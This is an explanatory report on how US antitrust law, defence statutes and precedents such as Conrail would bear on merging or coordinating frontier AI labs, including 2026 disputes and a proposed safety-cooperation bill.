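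Section 7 of the Act bars a company from buying another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly." Because of the word "may", a challenger only has to show that harm is likely, and can go to court before the merger happens.

Companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC before most acquisitions worth more than about $130 million, and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a longer notification form that had been in use for a year, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The ruling makes filing cheaper but would make little difference to a merger of leading labs, because the agencies would demand the documents anyway.

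A company that hires a start-up's founders and engineers and takes a nonexclusive licence to its technology often doesn't have to report the deal to the antitrust agencies, because it has not bought shares or assets. Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, took this form. Two labs could bring most of their researchers together in the same way, but the agencies could still investigate, since they can also examine unreported deals. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January that his staff were examining whether companies were using these deals to evade the rules.

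In 2023 the agencies issued guidelines explaining how they judge mergers. The Trump administration kept them in 2025, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated them as current in the third quarter of 2026. Judges do not have to follow the guidelines but often cite them.

The guidelines use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index with shares written as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000 instead of 1. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market.

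Suppose five labs hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the market for the most capable AI models. In the wider market for all AI models, each lab's share is half as large, and ten smaller developers hold 5 per cent each.

| | Most capable models | All AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Index before any merger | 2,250 | 813 |
| Index after the two largest labs merge | 3,750 | 1,188 |
| Share of the merged lab | 55% | 27.5% |
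| Index after the three largest labs merge | 5,950 | 1,738 |
| Share of the merged lab | 75% | 37.5% |

In the narrow market, both mergers far exceed the limits. In the wider one, a merger of two labs would not trigger the presumption, and a merger of three would trigger it only because of its 37.5 per cent share. Lawyers would therefore argue mainly about which market to use. The labs could cite the merger of the picture libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock, which the Justice Department cleared in February 2026 partly because AI image tools had become a competitive threat to both. They could also point to foreign developers. The head of an industry group for AI safety testified that foreign models were only four to six months behind American ones, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

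But that argument undermines the usual case for a national project, because the labs would have to tell a judge that customers can easily switch to a weaker model while telling the government that a slightly better one is worth a merger.

If the presumption applied, the labs could try to rebut it by showing that new competitors would enter or that customers would share in the merger's savings. They could hardly claim that one of them was failing, a defence that requires a grave probability of failure and a proper search for other buyers. The FTC recently took the search requirement seriously even for an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million in a year, objecting to its sale to a local competitor. The hospital found a buyer from outside its area.

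### National security in court

The antitrust agencies may decline to challenge a merger for reasons of national security, but courts do not recognise national security as a defence if someone sues. In 1963 the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Philadelphia banks and held that wider social or economic benefits could not save a merger that substantially lessened competition. Congress responded in 1966 by letting banks argue that a merger's benefits to the community outweighed its harm, but it has not created a similar defence for AI companies.

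Encouragement from officials would not protect the labs either. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for approving such schemes and the companies had not used it.

The Pentagon's opinion can still matter in court. When an agency asks a judge to halt a merger temporarily, the judge weighs the public interest, which includes defence. More often, the Pentagon influences the agencies' decisions before any court case, as it did with United Launch Alliance. The agencies are also more willing to accept promises about future conduct when the government is the only customer. An earlier issue of Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) gives the example of Northrop's 2018 purchase of the rocket motor maker Orbital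 ATK. Northrop had to keep selling motors to its three missile rivals. The Pentagon could easily notice if Northrop broke that promise, but nobody could monitor a merged AI lab's treatment of millions of customers as closely.

### A merger that federal agencies leave alone

The least forceful route, which needs no new law, is for the labs to agree to merge and for the antitrust agencies to let the waiting period run out without suing. A later administration could still sue, because the end of the waiting period does not make the merger lawful. In 1949 the Justice Department sued the chemical company DuPont over General Motors shares the company had bought about thirty years earlier, and eventually won.

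State attorneys general can also sue to block a merger. In 2026 the Justice Department declined to challenge the $110 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery by Paramount Skydance, another film and television company, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). Twelve states sued in July and settled in September for promises that included releasing 30 films a year in cinemas. A group of consumers also sued, but the Supreme Court refused to halt the takeover while their case continued, and the companies completed it the next day. The states and consumers could delay the deal and change its terms, but not stop it. The Justice Department has since begun handing some merger reviews to the states, but The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* describes these as local cases, such as those involving asphalt plants.

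The labs' owners would have to agree too. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board of the company that makes ChatGPT, although it held only about 26 per cent of the shares after a reorganisation in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent and has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A merged lab would have to honour those rights or buy them out. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the reorganisation, so they would probably examine any merger that weakened the foundation's control.

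In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, another project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A merger could fulfil this promise, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether another lab qualified.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. Since the directors must approve a merger before shareholders vote, the trustees could choose a board that would refuse. But Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. They therefore have more freedom than most directors to turn down a high offer, or to accept a lower one they think is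 safer.

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders who could vote to sell it, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns all of it. Alphabet's two founders control a majority of its votes, so supporting an offer to its shareholders over the board's objections, as the IRC did to help GEC win AEI, would not work. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, so merging it with another lab would mean either separating it again or including the rocket business.

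### Cooperation between separate labs

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Companies that want its full protection must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. If they then lose a lawsuit over activities described in the notice, they owe only actual damages plus costs, instead of the usual triple damages. Whether or not the companies notify, a court must weigh a qualifying venture's benefits against its harm before ruling it illegal.

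Labs could use the Act to share safety research or perhaps train a model together. No official has to approve the venture, but agencies, states and customers can still challenge it. The Act does not protect a merger, or an agreement that limits the research each member does on its own. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the Act's protection "only partial". Just Security adds that the Act rarely suits researchers who need to warn another lab about a danger at once, because they have no formal agreement to file notice of.

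Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 protects cooperation more fully. The president or a senior official can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between competitors after finding that conditions may threaten national defence. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including those under state law. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

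AI labs could use a section 708 agreement to test models together or protect them from theft. Opponents could argue that there was no real threat to national defence, or that the labs had done more than the agreement allowed. A permanent merger would fit badly with a procedure meant for temporary agreements that restrict competition as little as possible.

### Antitrust protection for safety work

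An agreement to pause or slow AI development carries the most legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually find a deal between competitors to limit output illegal without considering the competitors' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and checks on compliance, would prove that the labs had made an agreement. He sees little risk if each lab decides for itself when to stop, and the most risk if the labs sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be safer than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

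Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. A lab's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

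A permanent merger is legally safer than a temporary pause in one respect, because a single company cannot conspire with itself and a merged lab could therefore delay its models whenever it liked. The merger would have to be lawful under the Clayton Act, but a court would at least examine its effects. If labs cannot lawfully slow down together, some may come to see merging as the only way to do so.

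The courts may soon have to consider how far AI labs can coordinate. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and his main rivals publicly agreed. Six days later four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to anything, because public support for an idea is weaker evidence of a deal than a private promise to act on it.

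Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported Ferguson's response that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that the combination would protect large companies from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the labs did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

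Stanley Woodward, who is running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern, and the department is considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model, because it reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about threats. A similar statement would help labs report attacks to each other, but would not settle whether they could agree on when to release a model. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026.

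Four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. It would protect labs that share information or help each other to reduce certain dangers, such as biological weapons, theft by China, and AI systems that people cannot control. It would also let labs jointly delay models if they told the Justice Department first. If sued, a lab would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce these dangers, and the department could still ask a court to stop it.

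An earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would have let labs give each other "assistance", which it defined to include hardware, data and personnel. Labs could have lent each other chips and engineers for safety work, much as Sematech's members lent engineers to their consortium. But only an insubstantial part of that help could have served any other purpose, so labs could not have used it to build a better commercial model.

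Experts disagree about whether the labs need a law. Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One specialist pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Just Security, whose contributors helped develop the bill, replies that guidance cannot stop a state or a customer from suing. The September lawsuit supports that point. Guidance would probably be enough for ordinary threat reports, but the labs could not rely on a binding agreement to delay models without a statute.

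### Contracts, chips and priority orders

The government could also press labs to merge by promising its largest AI contracts to a combined bidder, as British ministers did with aircraft. Federal law generally requires open competition for contracts, with exceptions for national security, and a lab that lost out could protest to the government's auditors or to a court.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to end the company's contract, label it a risk to military supply chains, and use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic sued. In March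 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

The journalist Kevin Roose called the dispute an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization, according to Futurism. The dispute is also evidence that the government has limited power as a customer. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers were private, unlike those of the aircraft makers that merged in 1960. The label threatened Anthropic more than losing the contract did, because it could scare away companies that also work for the Pentagon.

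The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of all others and, in some circumstances, decide who receives scarce supplies. Neither power covers mergers, and the Act's original powers to take over property lapsed in 1953. But the government could use priority orders to control access to chips. If a supplier planned to make a million advanced chips in a year and the government claimed 600,000 for a national project, labs outside the project would have to compete for the remaining 400,000. A lab might then join the project to get chips. It could instead sue, arguing that the order's real purpose was to force a merger rather than supply national defence, but judges usually defer to the president on what defence requires.

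Unlike section 708, the power to issue priority orders is temporary. Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, and orders issued after that date are valid only if Congress has extended it again.

Export controls can work faster. The government imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026, according to Just Security. In June, Trump also asked labs to submit new models for review up to 30 days before release, but these reviews are voluntary. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump dropped a 90-day version after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to object. Since he gave way on the review period, he may find it hard to force the same people into a merger.

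### A special act of Congress

A president would need authorization from Congress to merge the labs against their will. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because no statute gave him that power and Congress had earlier decided against granting it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. An order to merge AI labs would have an even weaker legal basis than Truman's, because Truman left the steel companies separate and the Clayton Act restricts mergers directly.

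Congress could permit a merger that the labs wanted. It did this in 1966 for two professional football leagues, and in September 2026 the Senate voted 77 to 22 for an antitrust exemption for college sports. Such a law would stop federal and private antitrust suits, and state suits if it covered them, but the labs' boards and owners would still have to agree to the merger.

The creation of Conrail is the best American precedent for a compulsory merger. The Pennsylvania and New York Central railways merged voluntarily in 1968 to form Penn Central, which went bankrupt two years later. Congress passed a law in 1973 that set up a planning body to decide which lines to keep. In 1976 a new company, Conrail, took over most of Penn Central and five other bankrupt railways in the Northeast. The 1973 law protected the planners from antitrust suits and sent disputes to a special court.

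The railways' creditors objected that the government was making them give up property for too little. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974 because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall. The owners received shares in Conrail and certificates that required the government to pay the difference, plus interest, if the shares were worth less than a court's valuation of the property. Penn Central's estate settled for about $2.1 billion in 1981.

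Conrail lost money until the 1980s, when Congress loosened the regulation of railway prices and let the company drop passenger services. The government had put in about $7 billion by then. It sold Conrail to the public in 1987 for about $1.6 billion. Two competing railways bought Conrail and divided most of its lines between them in 1999.

Paying for AI labs would be much harder. The Constitution requires just compensation for property that the government takes, which normally means its market value. The bankrupt railways were worth little as operating businesses. OpenAI alone would cost $1.4 trillion at the valuation it was seeking in 2026, about a fifth of annual federal spending. Congress could pay the owners in shares of the merged lab, as it did with Conrail, but taxpayers would owe the difference if the merger failed. The government also could not lower the price by announcing its plan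 first, because courts ignore changes in value that the plan itself causes.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the government shares in the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time tax of 50 per cent, paid in stock. If the shares carried votes, the government would have nearly enough to approve a merger, although the OpenAI Foundation would still choose the company's board. Owners would probably argue in court that the tax was really a seizure of their property. They might also argue that it was a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

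A government that owned the labs would also have less reason to enforce competition law against them. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) therefore proposes putting any public shares in a separate fund, limiting or suspending their voting rights, and giving the companies no protection from antitrust law. With those safeguards, the government could share in the labs' profits but could not use its shares to merge them.
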